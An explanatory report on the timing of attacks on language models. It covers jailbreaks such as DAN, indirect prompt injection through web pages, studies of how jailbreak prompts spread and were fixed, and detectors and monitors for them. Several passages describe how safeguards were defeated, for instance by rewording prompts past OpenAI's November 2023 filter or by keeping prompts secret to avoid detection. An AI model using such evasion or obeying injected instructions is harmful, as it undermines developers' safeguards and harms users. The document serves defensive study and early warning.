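# Early warning of new attacks on language models: the time between discovery, publication and mass misuse

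## How an attack goes from discovery to mass use, and what counts as early warning

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text, which lets it answer questions, write computer code or summarise documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Developers, the companies that make these models, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Many developers also add a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Users and researchers regularly find ways around these protections. A technique can spread from one person to thousands, and the time this takes determines whether a warning can reach defenders first. Security vendors, the companies that sell protection or threat information, offer such warnings commercially. They often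 sell them as a threat feed, a subscription that delivers descriptions or signatures of attacks. Researchers have measured the corresponding intervals for attacks on ordinary software for more than twenty-five years.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its developer meant to block. For example, the maker of a children's quiz might instruct its model never to reveal an answer before the child has guessed. A child could get the answers anyway by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud. Most jailbreaks work only for some topics. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is far more useful to someone who wants to misuse the model. Researchers measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when someone uses it.

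In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, the owner of a recipe website might hide a line on a page telling AI systems to recommend a particular brand of flour. An assistant asked to summarise the recipe would then include the advertisement in its summary. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from a web page rather than the user. Emails and shared documents can also carry such instructions. Models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions they should follow.

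The two attacks leave traces in different places, which affects who can give warning. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and most of the evidence is in the developer's conversation records. An indirect injection makes the user the victim. The attacker, who may never open the assistant, plants text on a web page or in a mailbox, where a security vendor has some chance of seeing it.

### Six dates

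The usual model for the life of a software flaw comes from *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which distinguishes seven states. A flaw is born when a product containing it goes into use. Discovery happens when someone realises that the flaw affects security, and disclosure when the discoverer tells others, whether a public mailing list or only the manufacturer. Correction is the release of a repair. Publicity begins when the news spreads widely. Scripting happens when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can use it, and written "cookbooks" count. The flaw dies when the number of systems it can still harm becomes insignificant. Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, but the other states can come in almost any order.

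To see how the states related to actual break-ins, Arbaugh and colleagues took the three flaws with the most recorded incidents between 1996 and 1999 in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security reports. The clearest case was a flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers. Jennifer Myers posted the flaw to a public mailing list on 5 February 1996, and advisories with a remedy followed within weeks. A script for exploiting it appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose markedly only in August, six months after disclosure, and continued until November 1998. Flaws in a mail server and in the software that translates internet names into addresses followed a broadly similar pattern. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off widespread intrusion, and that almost all the reported intrusions were preventable because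 repairs had been available for at least a month.

Three flaws chosen because they caused the most trouble cannot represent software in general, and the break-in reports come only from victims who chose to report. The phf case is still relevant to language models. An attacker only had to request a suitably written web address, so the attack was easy even without a script, yet mass intrusion began only after the script appeared. Ease of copying may be necessary for mass use but not enough to cause it.

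For models, six dates cover the same ground.

| Date | What happens | Why it can be hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone first finds that the technique works | Often known only as "no later than" some day |
| Report to the developer | Someone tells the company that makes the model | May never happen, or may stay private |
| Publication | The public can first read the technique | Usually the firmest date, though an obscure forum post may precede a famous paper |
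| First malicious use | Someone uses it to cause harm, as opposed to testing or play | The earliest documented use may not be the earliest use |
| Mass use | Many unconnected people use it, or use reaches a scale that someone has counted | Depends on what the count includes |
| Fix | The developer puts a protection in place | May consist of several partial measures |

This scheme omits birth because the weakness is normally present from a model's release, and death because outsiders can seldom observe it. Disclosure has two dates, one for telling the developer and one for telling the public, because in coordinated disclosure the discoverer informs the affected companies first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Scripting has no date of its own because a jailbreak is often a piece of text that others can paste, so publishing it also packages it for reuse. Events may not follow the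 table's order. For example, a criminal may discover a technique and misuse it for months before any developer hears of it.

Discovery is the weakest of the six. Arbaugh and colleagues noted that the original discovery often can't be known, because the discoverer may never disclose it. The problem is greater for jailbreaks, because someone can stumble on one in idle conversation and not recognise it as a technique.

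### Lead time, response time and a test for warnings

Lead time is the time from a usable warning, at time *W*, to the start of mass use, at time *M*. Response time, *R*, is the time a defender needs after the warning to put a protection in place. The warning comes soon enough only if the lead time, *M* − *W*, is greater than *R*.

A useful warning must arrive in time, be specific enough to act on, and come from a source with few enough false alarms that people still act on its warnings.

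An invented case shows how the conditions work. On 2 March a student finds that a form of role-play makes a popular model write fake product reviews, which its developer meant to block. She reports the method to the developer on 9 March and describes it on a public forum on 30 March. On 3 April a merchant uses it to write fake reviews of kettles he sells. By 20 April the developer has counted a thousand unconnected accounts using the method, which this example treats as mass use. On 27 April the developer switches on a classifier that stops most attempts.

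The developer received a usable warning, a detailed private report, on 9 March. This gave it a lead time of 42 days, a week less than the 49 days it needed.

For a shopping site that carries the reviews, the warning time starts at a different point. Its security vendor notices the forum post and sends a description with examples on 2 April, which leaves the site 18 days before mass use. The site needs five days to adjust its filter, so it is ready on 7 April, well before mass use but after the first dishonest kettle review. A defender can be ready for mass use and still be too late to stop the first misuser, who may be the most dangerous one.

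Suppose the vendor had instead written on 10 March only that new ways of faking reviews were in circulation. The message would have been true and early, but the site would have had nothing to filter for, so the lead time would not have started. Now suppose the vendor had sent sixty detailed alerts that month and only the one about role-play was followed by an attack. At five working days each, acting on all of them would have taken the site 300 working days, and its staff would probably have stopped acting on them well before the alert that mattered.

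Let *p* be the share of alerts followed by a real attack (the rest are false alarms), *c* the burden of responding to one alert, and *h* the harm that a timely response prevents when the attack is real. Acting on every alert is worthwhile only if *p* × *h* exceeds *c*. A low *p* can be tolerable when the burden is small or the harm is grave, so no single rate of false alarms suits every defender.

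The defender learns *M* only afterwards, so on the day an alert arrives, they have to guess the available lead time from past attacks. For ordinary software, there is a good deal of evidence to base that guess on.

### The record for ordinary software

Years can pass between the private discovery of a flaw and public knowledge of it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private source, covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted zero-day flaws, which the study defined as flaws with no publicly released fix. Their average life expectancy after initial discovery was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

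Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. Over one-year intervals, the median share of a stockpile that others had discovered and disclosed was about 5.7 percent. The share fell below 1 percent for 90-day intervals and rose to 40 percent when the whole 14 years was treated as one interval. The low yearly figure suggests that outsiders are unlikely to find and disclose a given secret flaw within a year, but it may partly reflect the source of the data. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that people who search for exploitable flaws privately may look for different things and use different methods than people who search in order to publish. The data also could not include rediscoveries that were kept secret, so the true rate is probably higher.

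This secrecy does not protect the people the discoverer chooses to attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long attackers had used flaws before the public learned of them. They used the security vendor Symantec's records of program files downloaded on 11 million real computers. They started with malicious files that Symantec had since linked to publicly listed flaws, then searched the older records for the day each file first appeared. If a file appeared before its flaw was announced, they had found an attack that nobody could have recognised at the time.

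The search found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to pre-disclosure attacks. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days and a median of about eight months. Attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose abruptly, by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

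Of the six dates, first malicious use came long before publication, and mass use came after it. The size of the jump is somewhat uncertain, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. Their method also missed 24 flaws of the same type that Symantec's analysts already knew about, many of which were exploited with files that changed from one victim to the next. But neither problem seems large enough to account for growth of several orders of magnitude. An early warning would in principle be most useful during the months of quiet use, and GreyNoise, a company that records scanning across the internet, has reported surges of probing before some disclosures. The Symantec data contained evidence of the attacks throughout those months, but it could be recognized only once the flaw was public.

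Bilge and Dumitras looked at all the flaws that attackers used against individual computers and found exploits for 42 percent of them in the field within 30 days of disclosure. That is faster than the six months in the phf case, but those six months ran until intrusions surged, which happens later than a first exploit.

The newest figures come from companies that track exploitation as a business, and they count from different events. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, counts from the release of a patch and estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). A negative number means exploitation began before the patch was released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck, a vendor of vulnerability data, counts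 from the day a flaw is published in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from publication to evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.

Both can be right. A mean can fall below zero because attackers used a few flaws very long before the repair, so it does not by itself establish that they usually strike first. Counts give better support for that reading. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that, of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant examined, attackers first used 97 before a repair was available. VulnCheck covers a wider range of flaws, including old ones that attackers took up only recently. A third of its cases for early 2026 concern content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of these involve WordPress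 add-ons.

The spread of VulnCheck's 495 cases is more informative than either average. In 23.4 percent, evidence of exploitation dates from the day of the public entry or earlier. Another 15.2 percent followed within 31 days. More than a month passed in the remaining 61 percent, and more than four years in 11 percent. A defender who relied on public notice alone would have had no lead time over the first attacker in nearly a quarter of cases and ample time in most of the others. The first known exploitation is not yet mass use, so lead time in the strict sense would be longer. But first exploitation often goes unnoticed or unreported, a caveat Google Cloud attached to an earlier analysis of the same kind, and the measured interval is then longer than the real one.

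VulnCheck's figures also give a rough idea of the false-alarm problem. In the first half of 2026 it added about 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 that entered the CVE list. If a service forwarded every new entry as a warning, *p* would be near 0.014, and responding to all of them would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented were about 70 times the cost of a response. The ratio had been 2.7 per 100 in late 2023. It fell because new entries grew faster than exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, entries rose by 45 percent from the preceding six months, while exploited flaws rose by 10 percent. Attackers will exploit some of the recent entries later, so the eventual share may be higher.

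The best available measure of response time is a deadline. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) directed federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on the rest. According to the software company Automox, the shortest deadline is three calendar days, whereas the older rules allowed 15 days for systems open to the internet and roughly two weeks for flaws known to have been exploited. A deadline shows what a government thinks is achievable, and actual repairs may take longer. Even full compliance would not prevent attacks that begin before anyone has announced the flaw.

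### Where the comparison with software fails

An entry in the CVE list names a product and its affected versions, so an administrator can check whether the warning applies to what is installed. A jailbreak is an idea about how to phrase a request, and a defender has to try it on a given model to find out whether that model is susceptible. This may take many attempts, since the same words may succeed once and fail the next time. The developer may also have changed the model in the meantime without announcing it.

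Rewording causes a related problem. A signature that matches the published text of a jailbreak will miss a paraphrase, and users can write one in seconds or ask another model to do it. The antivirus industry has the same difficulty with malicious files that change their form, the kind that eluded Bilge and Dumitras, but a user can change every word of a prompt and keep its effect. A threat feed can share an exact sample, which is easy to act on but soon out of date, or a description of the general idea, which stays useful longer but is harder to turn into a filter that doesn't affect innocent users. Rewording also makes the date of discovery uncertain, because whether two differently worded prompts use the same technique is a matter of judgment, and the answer can move the date by months.

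A jailbreak may also work on models from other developers. Software flaws can spread in a similar way through shared code, as when the phf program shipped with two different web servers, but the manufacturers could at least establish who had shipped the faulty component. Two language models can share a weakness without sharing any code, because their developers trained them in similar ways on similar text. Reporting a jailbreak to one company therefore does not inform everyone who needs to know, and the discoverer may have no way to tell who else is affected. It is also uncertain whether others will soon find the same jailbreak independently. Ablon and Bogart found low rates of rediscovery, but for software flaws that took specialists to find. Their median of 22 days to develop a working exploit has no real counterpart for jailbreaks, which already work when they are discovered. Rediscovery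 is probably more common among jailbreaks, although any count would miss much of it if attackers saved their jailbreaks for later.

Jailbreaks differ most from software vulnerabilities in how they are fixed. A software fix normally removes one identifiable mistake. For a jailbreak, the developer can train the model further, add or retrain a classifier, limit a feature, or close the accounts of misusers. Each measure lowers the attack success rate but may block legitimate requests, and a reworded version of the attack can still work. The date of the fix is therefore often the date of the first measure that made a noticeable difference.

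Developers who run a model on their own computers have an advantage over the software makers of the 1990s because they don't depend on users to install repairs. Arbaugh and colleagues traced most intrusions to administrators who had not installed a repair that already existed. A new classifier, by contrast, protects every user of the developer's service as soon as the developer turns it on. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, lack this advantage because they cannot change copies that other people already hold. Prompt injection falls between these cases. The weakness is in the model, but the damage usually passes through a particular product, such as an email assistant with permission to send messages. The maker of that product can withdraw the permission within hours, even if the model stays as vulnerable as before.

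## The ChatGPT jailbreak prompts shared online in 2023

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was the best known of the early jailbreaks. The prompt asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and DAN appeared on Reddit about two weeks later. Its creator, a college student who posted as walkerspider, had seen users of the r/ChatGPT forum making deliberately "evil" versions of the model and wanted a neutral one. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023).

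The exact date of the original post is slightly uncertain. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December 2022 but credits it to a user other than walkerspider. Slashdot, a technology news site, carried an excerpt from walkerspider's chat in which ChatGPT, speaking as DAN, gives the date as 14 December. This is weak evidence, because the excerpt was meant to show that ChatGPT would make up a date when playing DAN. But the two accounts differ by only a day, and Getahun also places the original post in December.

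Dozens of Reddit users then built their own versions. On 4 February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* describes as a development of walkerspider's original. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular the post would get compared with those of other DAN makers. People who want an audience have little reason to keep a discovery to themselves, and DAN seems to have been secret for almost no time, whereas the software exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

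None of the makers Getahun interviewed mentioned reporting a prompt to OpenAI before posting it. But OpenAI could read r/ChatGPT, so a public post could also warn the company. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users were in effect helping the company build its guardrails.

### 1,405 jailbreaks in 131 families

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of how such prompts spread. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, a major venue for security research, published it in 2024. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits, six servers (group chats) on the messaging platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers classed 1,405 of the prompts,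 or 9.3 percent, as jailbreaks, mainly using the tags users had given them. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts involved, 632 shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over about eight months and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to newer models, including one from Google.

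To find out which prompts descended from one another, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked prompts whose similarity exceeded a threshold and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. This produced 131 clusters ("communities" in their paper, "families" here). Three other clustering algorithms gave between 127 and 140 families, so the count does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. Because the method compares wording, a prompt that reused another's idea but was rewritten from scratch would count as a new family. DAN is a keyword in several of the largest families.

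Few families spread widely, and 90.84 percent contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the large families reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Part of this difference is to be expected, since a family with three prompts has fewer chances to appear in seven places than one with thirty. If a security vendor had sent its customers an alert for each new family, only about one alert in eleven would have concerned a family that went on to spread widely. Even if every widely shared family had led to a real attack, acting on all the alerts would have been worthwhile only if the harm prevented per attack was more than about 11 times the cost of responding to one alert. The ratio would be higher if some of the widely shared families did no harm.

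Shen and colleagues suggested that effective prompts spread because users pass on what works, which would let a vendor identify the important families early by testing their prompts. Their own tests give this explanation only modest support. They tried 55 prompts from the 11 most prominent families and 129 from the rest on GPT-3.5, using questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering. The average attack success rate was 0.685 for the prominent families and 0.644 for the others. In the prominent families, 27 percent of prompts had a success rate above 0.95, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. That 12 percent was 16 prompts that worked almost every time but had hardly spread, so a vendor that ranked threats by popularity would have missed them.

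### How long the prompts took to travel

The first DAN-type prompt in the data dates from 8 January 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a subreddit for sharing prompts. Variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord on 9 February. These dates show when the prompts first appear in the collection, which is later than when they began to circulate. DAN had been on r/ChatGPT, the largest ChatGPT forum, since mid-December, but the prompts collected from that forum begin only in February. Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks there by the tags on users' posts, and early posts may not have had the relevant tags. If the guide of 15 December was the first, DAN reached a second subreddit within 24 days.

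Families of jailbreak prompts usually reached prompt-sharing websites last. On average, a family appeared there 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. A vendor that watched the forums could have used this time to warn customers before a prompt reached the websites, where people who don't follow the forums can easily find it. But nobody knows whether mass use began on the websites, so the 23 days can't be treated as the lead time before mass use. r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million member accounts by the end of the data collection, so a prompt posted there could have reached many users on the first day.

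Secrecy made the interval much longer for one family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy". It took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord members explicitly asked one another not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The family's prompts date from 3 April to 9 September 2023. If the first of them was on Discord, the family reached Reddit around 23 August, little more than two weeks before its last recorded prompt. An observer on the Discord server could have given more than three months' notice before the prompts reached websites.

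Even this may understate what secrecy can achieve, because Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and chose from the 20 with the most members. Groups determined to stay hidden would not have been listed, so the data omit any prompts that never left those groups.

The usual route also changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75 percent, and two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users publish and tag prompts. A vendor that relied on the 23-day lag would have had no warning of those two. The shift may be partly due to labelling, however. Another research team re-examined the collection and set aside 1,036 FlowGPT entries as single-purpose role-play, mostly long stories written to obtain explicit content,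 so some of the apparent growth may be in erotic fiction rather than universal jailbreaks.

### Eight months online, then a repair

Some prompts still worked after being publicly available for months. Five had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's more capable model, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other developers' models. The best achieved a success rate of 0.910 on Google's PaLM2 and 0.973 on ChatGLM, from the Chinese company ZhipuAI. Other developers could have learned about weaknesses in their own models by reading forums about ChatGPT.

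To see whether OpenAI had responded, Shen and colleagues tried the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, with these success rates:

| Version | Prominent families, average | Prominent families, best prompt | Other families, average | Other families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June 2023 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November 2023 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

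Very little changed between March and June, but in the version of 6 November, about 71 percent of the prompts from the prominent families had a success rate below 0.1. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard evidently responded to the text of the jailbreak, because the model refused even a harmless question, such as the sum of one and one, when they attached one of the disabled prompts to it. When they asked the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, the model answered about 42 percent of them, much the same share as in March. The share was this high because many of the questions concerned topics on which the model rarely refused, such as legal advice or political lobbying. By November, adding a typical jailbreak therefore made an answer less likely.

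As expected, this kind of safeguard was vulnerable to rewording. Changing 1 percent of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 0.477 to 0.517, changing 5 percent raised it to 0.778, and changing 10 percent raised it to 0.857. Across all the prompts from the prominent families, different methods of automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, restoring roughly 30 to 50 percent of what the prompts had lost since June. Improving on the original wording usually took fewer than ten attempts. Three prompts from the less prominent families still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time without rewording.

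By this measure, OpenAI responded slowly, with nearly 11 months between the first DAN guide and the November version. OpenAI may have added the safeguard at any point after the June version, and it may have protected the ChatGPT website in other ways before then. According to Know Your Meme, the company tried to stop DAN in late 2022 and early 2023. But the warning was public throughout, so a lack of notice cannot explain a delay of months.

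The last prompt in the original DAN family dates from 11 October. Shen and colleagues suggested that developers' fixes may also have ended this family, but the timing fits poorly. The June version was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one, and the last prompt came nearly four weeks before the November version. Users may instead have moved on to newer prompts.

Shen and colleagues tested three classifiers that defenders could have put in front of the model, and none reduced the average success rate of the jailbreak prompts by much. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced it by 0.091, Together's product by 0.030 and Nvidia's by 0.019. OpenAI's tool worked much better against the single most effective prompt, reducing its success rate by 0.431.

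### Keeping a detector up to date

If new jailbreak prompts keep replacing old ones, a classifier trained on jailbreaks from the spring should get worse over the rest of the year. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens and whether a detector can keep itself up to date. They needed dated examples of both jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Developers do not release their users' conversations, so the researchers had to build part of the dataset themselves.

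Their dataset covers late February to late December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. They are drawn from 76 distinct jailbreaks found in 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted prompts up or down. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, and each draw was equally likely to follow a simple model of a novice or of an experienced user. The novice picks a prompt with probability proportional to *v*, its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on that day, because popular prompts are easy to find. The experienced user follows trends and picks with probability proportional to d*v*/d*t*, the rate at which net votes are growing. Under either model, a prompt with a negative value is never picked.

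The other 900 jailbreaks come from the data that Shen and colleagues released, which is larger than the set analysed in their paper. After removing duplicates, Piet and colleagues had 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks. They relabelled these, partly by hand, and kept the roughly one third that were universal. Most of the jailbreaks came without a harmful request, so they attached a different one to each. The benign requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

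The first test used a fixed detector, a small language model trained only on the first month of data. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent.

The usual remedy is to have people label new examples, which is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead. At the end of each week, they used the current detector to label all of that week's prompts as jailbreaks or benign, added the prompts to the training set as if those labels were correct, and retrained the detector for the next week. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 percent of benign requests, the self-trained detector caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8 percent for the fixed detector. A third version, retrained each week on correct labels for every prompt, also caught 99.7 percent, so human labelling after the first month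 brought no measurable benefit.

Self-training works only if the detector's own labels are nearly always right. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer get its false-alarm rate down to 0.1 percent. At a rate of 0.3 percent, it caught 97.3 percent of jailbreaks, but only 95.6 percent if they retrained it monthly. They also tried to save money by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. This was slightly worse than never retraining, probably because the detector is also most likely to mislabel the cases it is unsure about.

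The results are impressive, but the data made the task easier than it would be in practice. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks were drawn from only 76 texts, so each text appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request attached. Once the detector has labelled a text correctly a few times, later appearances are easy to recognise. JailbreakChat also stopped updating after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, so much of the later change in the simulated data probably reflects shifting votes on old prompts. Piet and colleagues attributed the success of self-training to how slowly universal jailbreaks change, but some of that slowness may come from the simulation. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it, whereas the November safeguard had failed against simple rewording.

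Piet and colleagues also treated the day a prompt's net vote peaked as the day it first appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. This makes sense for a model of what most users were trying, but it leaves out the weeks between a prompt's first posting and its popularity, when a warning would be most useful.

### A monitor for jailbreaks nobody has seen

Self-training fails when an attack looks nothing like the earlier ones, so Piet and colleagues built a second tool, the active monitor, which identifies a jailbreak by its effect. It relies on universal jailbreaks working for many different harmful requests.

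The monitor first checks the model's answer with OpenAI's moderation tool and continues only if the answer appears harmful. A language model then separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The monitor combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

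The different types matter because a prompt written for a single purpose often makes the test model ignore the new request and answer the original one. All ten answers then show the same type of harm, and the prompt does not pass the threshold. If the text was not a jailbreak, the test model normally refuses the new requests.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5 percent of all attempts, including unsuccessful ones that it was not designed to detect. The self-trained detector did better on both measures. But the monitor did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 79 percent of the GCG prompts and 51 percent of the AutoDAN prompts, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the self-trained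 detector. Most of the monitor's misses occurred because these attacks contain strings of nonsense, which made the request hard to separate from the rest of the prompt.

WildChat gives a rough idea of how much work false alarms would cause. While cleaning its data, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 requests, or 0.27 percent. At that rate, 10,000 requests would contain 27 jailbreaks. A detector with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would flag nearly all of them along with ten innocent requests, so about three quarters of its alerts would be real. At 1 percent, the monitor would add about 100 innocent requests, and only about one alert in five would be real. Piet and colleagues therefore proposed using the monitor to bring possible new threats to human analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

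The monitor can act only after a jailbreak has succeeded, so it cannot prevent the first misuse. Unlike forum reading, however, it could reveal a jailbreak that its discoverer never posted. It needs access to users' prompts and the model's answers, which a vendor would have only for customers who sent their traffic through its product.

### Sharing compared with harm

Both studies cover only 2023 and count prompts rather than victims. The number of reposts doesn't measure harm, since 40 people may have reposted a prompt as a joke, while a single fraudster may have done serious damage with one kept private. Neither study dates the first malicious use of DAN or any other prompt. Nor can either show when mass use began, because reposts and votes are only indirect signs of how many people tried a prompt.

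Conversation records come closer to showing how people used jailbreaks. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined more than 2.2 million conversations, including those in WildChat. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's words and the model's answer were toxic, and about 1.6 percent of conversations met this definition. It includes many exchanges that were merely rude and leaves out polite requests for dangerous help, so it cannot show how any particular technique spread. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while that of the model's answers fell in June 2023 and stayed lower.

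This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding of almost no improvement in the June version, because the two teams measured different things. A model can become less offensive in ordinary conversation and remain just as willing to answer forbidden questions when someone uses a good jailbreak. Creo and colleagues also found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, which suggests that a lack of skill does little to slow the spread of this kind of misuse.

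Evidence from criminals' own forums suggests that popular jailbreak prompts did not necessarily cause much damage. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a database of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and chat channels. They concluded that accounts of jailbroken models as hacking instructors were overstated. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. AI had made a difference mainly in fraud and automation that already operated at scale, such as fake social media accounts and some romance scams, and most of the adoption involved mainstream products. The researchers also found encouraging signs that the models' guardrails were limiting new forms of harm. Their study leaves out organised crime groups and states, and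 misuse such as abusive images may follow a different pattern.

*PrompTrend*, a preprint by Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to an update on how these prompts are shared. They collected 198 distinct attacks from online communities between January and May 2025, 43 percent of them from Discord and 31 percent from Reddit. The study did not monitor FlowGPT or similar websites, so these figures do not show that users had gone back to Discord. Gasmi and colleagues also tested 71 variations of each attack on nine commercial models. About 2 percent of the attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models between 0.6 and 4.1 percent.

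This is far below the 0.685 that Shen and colleagues measured on the GPT-3.5 of March 2023. Models had probably become harder to jailbreak, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since many of the 71 alterations may have spoiled attacks that worked in their original form. The preprint's counts are also hard to rely on, because one passage gives 2,800 as the number of distinct attacks that qualified for detailed assessment and another gives 198 as the number tested. It reports no intervals to compare with the 23, 109 and 142 days from 2023. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest each attack after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but their published results cover only one round.

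## Prompt injection, from a private report in 2022 to attacks on the open web

The earliest known report of prompt injection was private, unlike DAN, whose makers wanted an audience and published almost at once. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Preamble had found that text submitted to GPT-3 for classification could override the instructions that came with it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. It favoured marking every piece of text as trusted or untrusted so that the model would take instructions only from trusted text, as the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* describes.

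Preamble released the report on 22 September 2022. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Preamble's Jon Cefalu claimed to have discovered the problem on the day he reported it. His reasons for going public were that the attack was in the news and people had begun to use it. The May date comes from Preamble's own copy of the correspondence. Selvi accepted that date in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) and credited Cefalu with the report and Riley Goodside with the publication.

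### A public demonstration and a mocked Twitter bot

Goodside, a data scientist, posted his demonstration on Twitter on 12 September 2022 (11 September by some accounts, probably because of time zones). He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed that instruction. Warning the model in advance that the text might contain a trick did not help.

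Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the website passes them to its database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar defence for language models, but within days he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew of no reliable one. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

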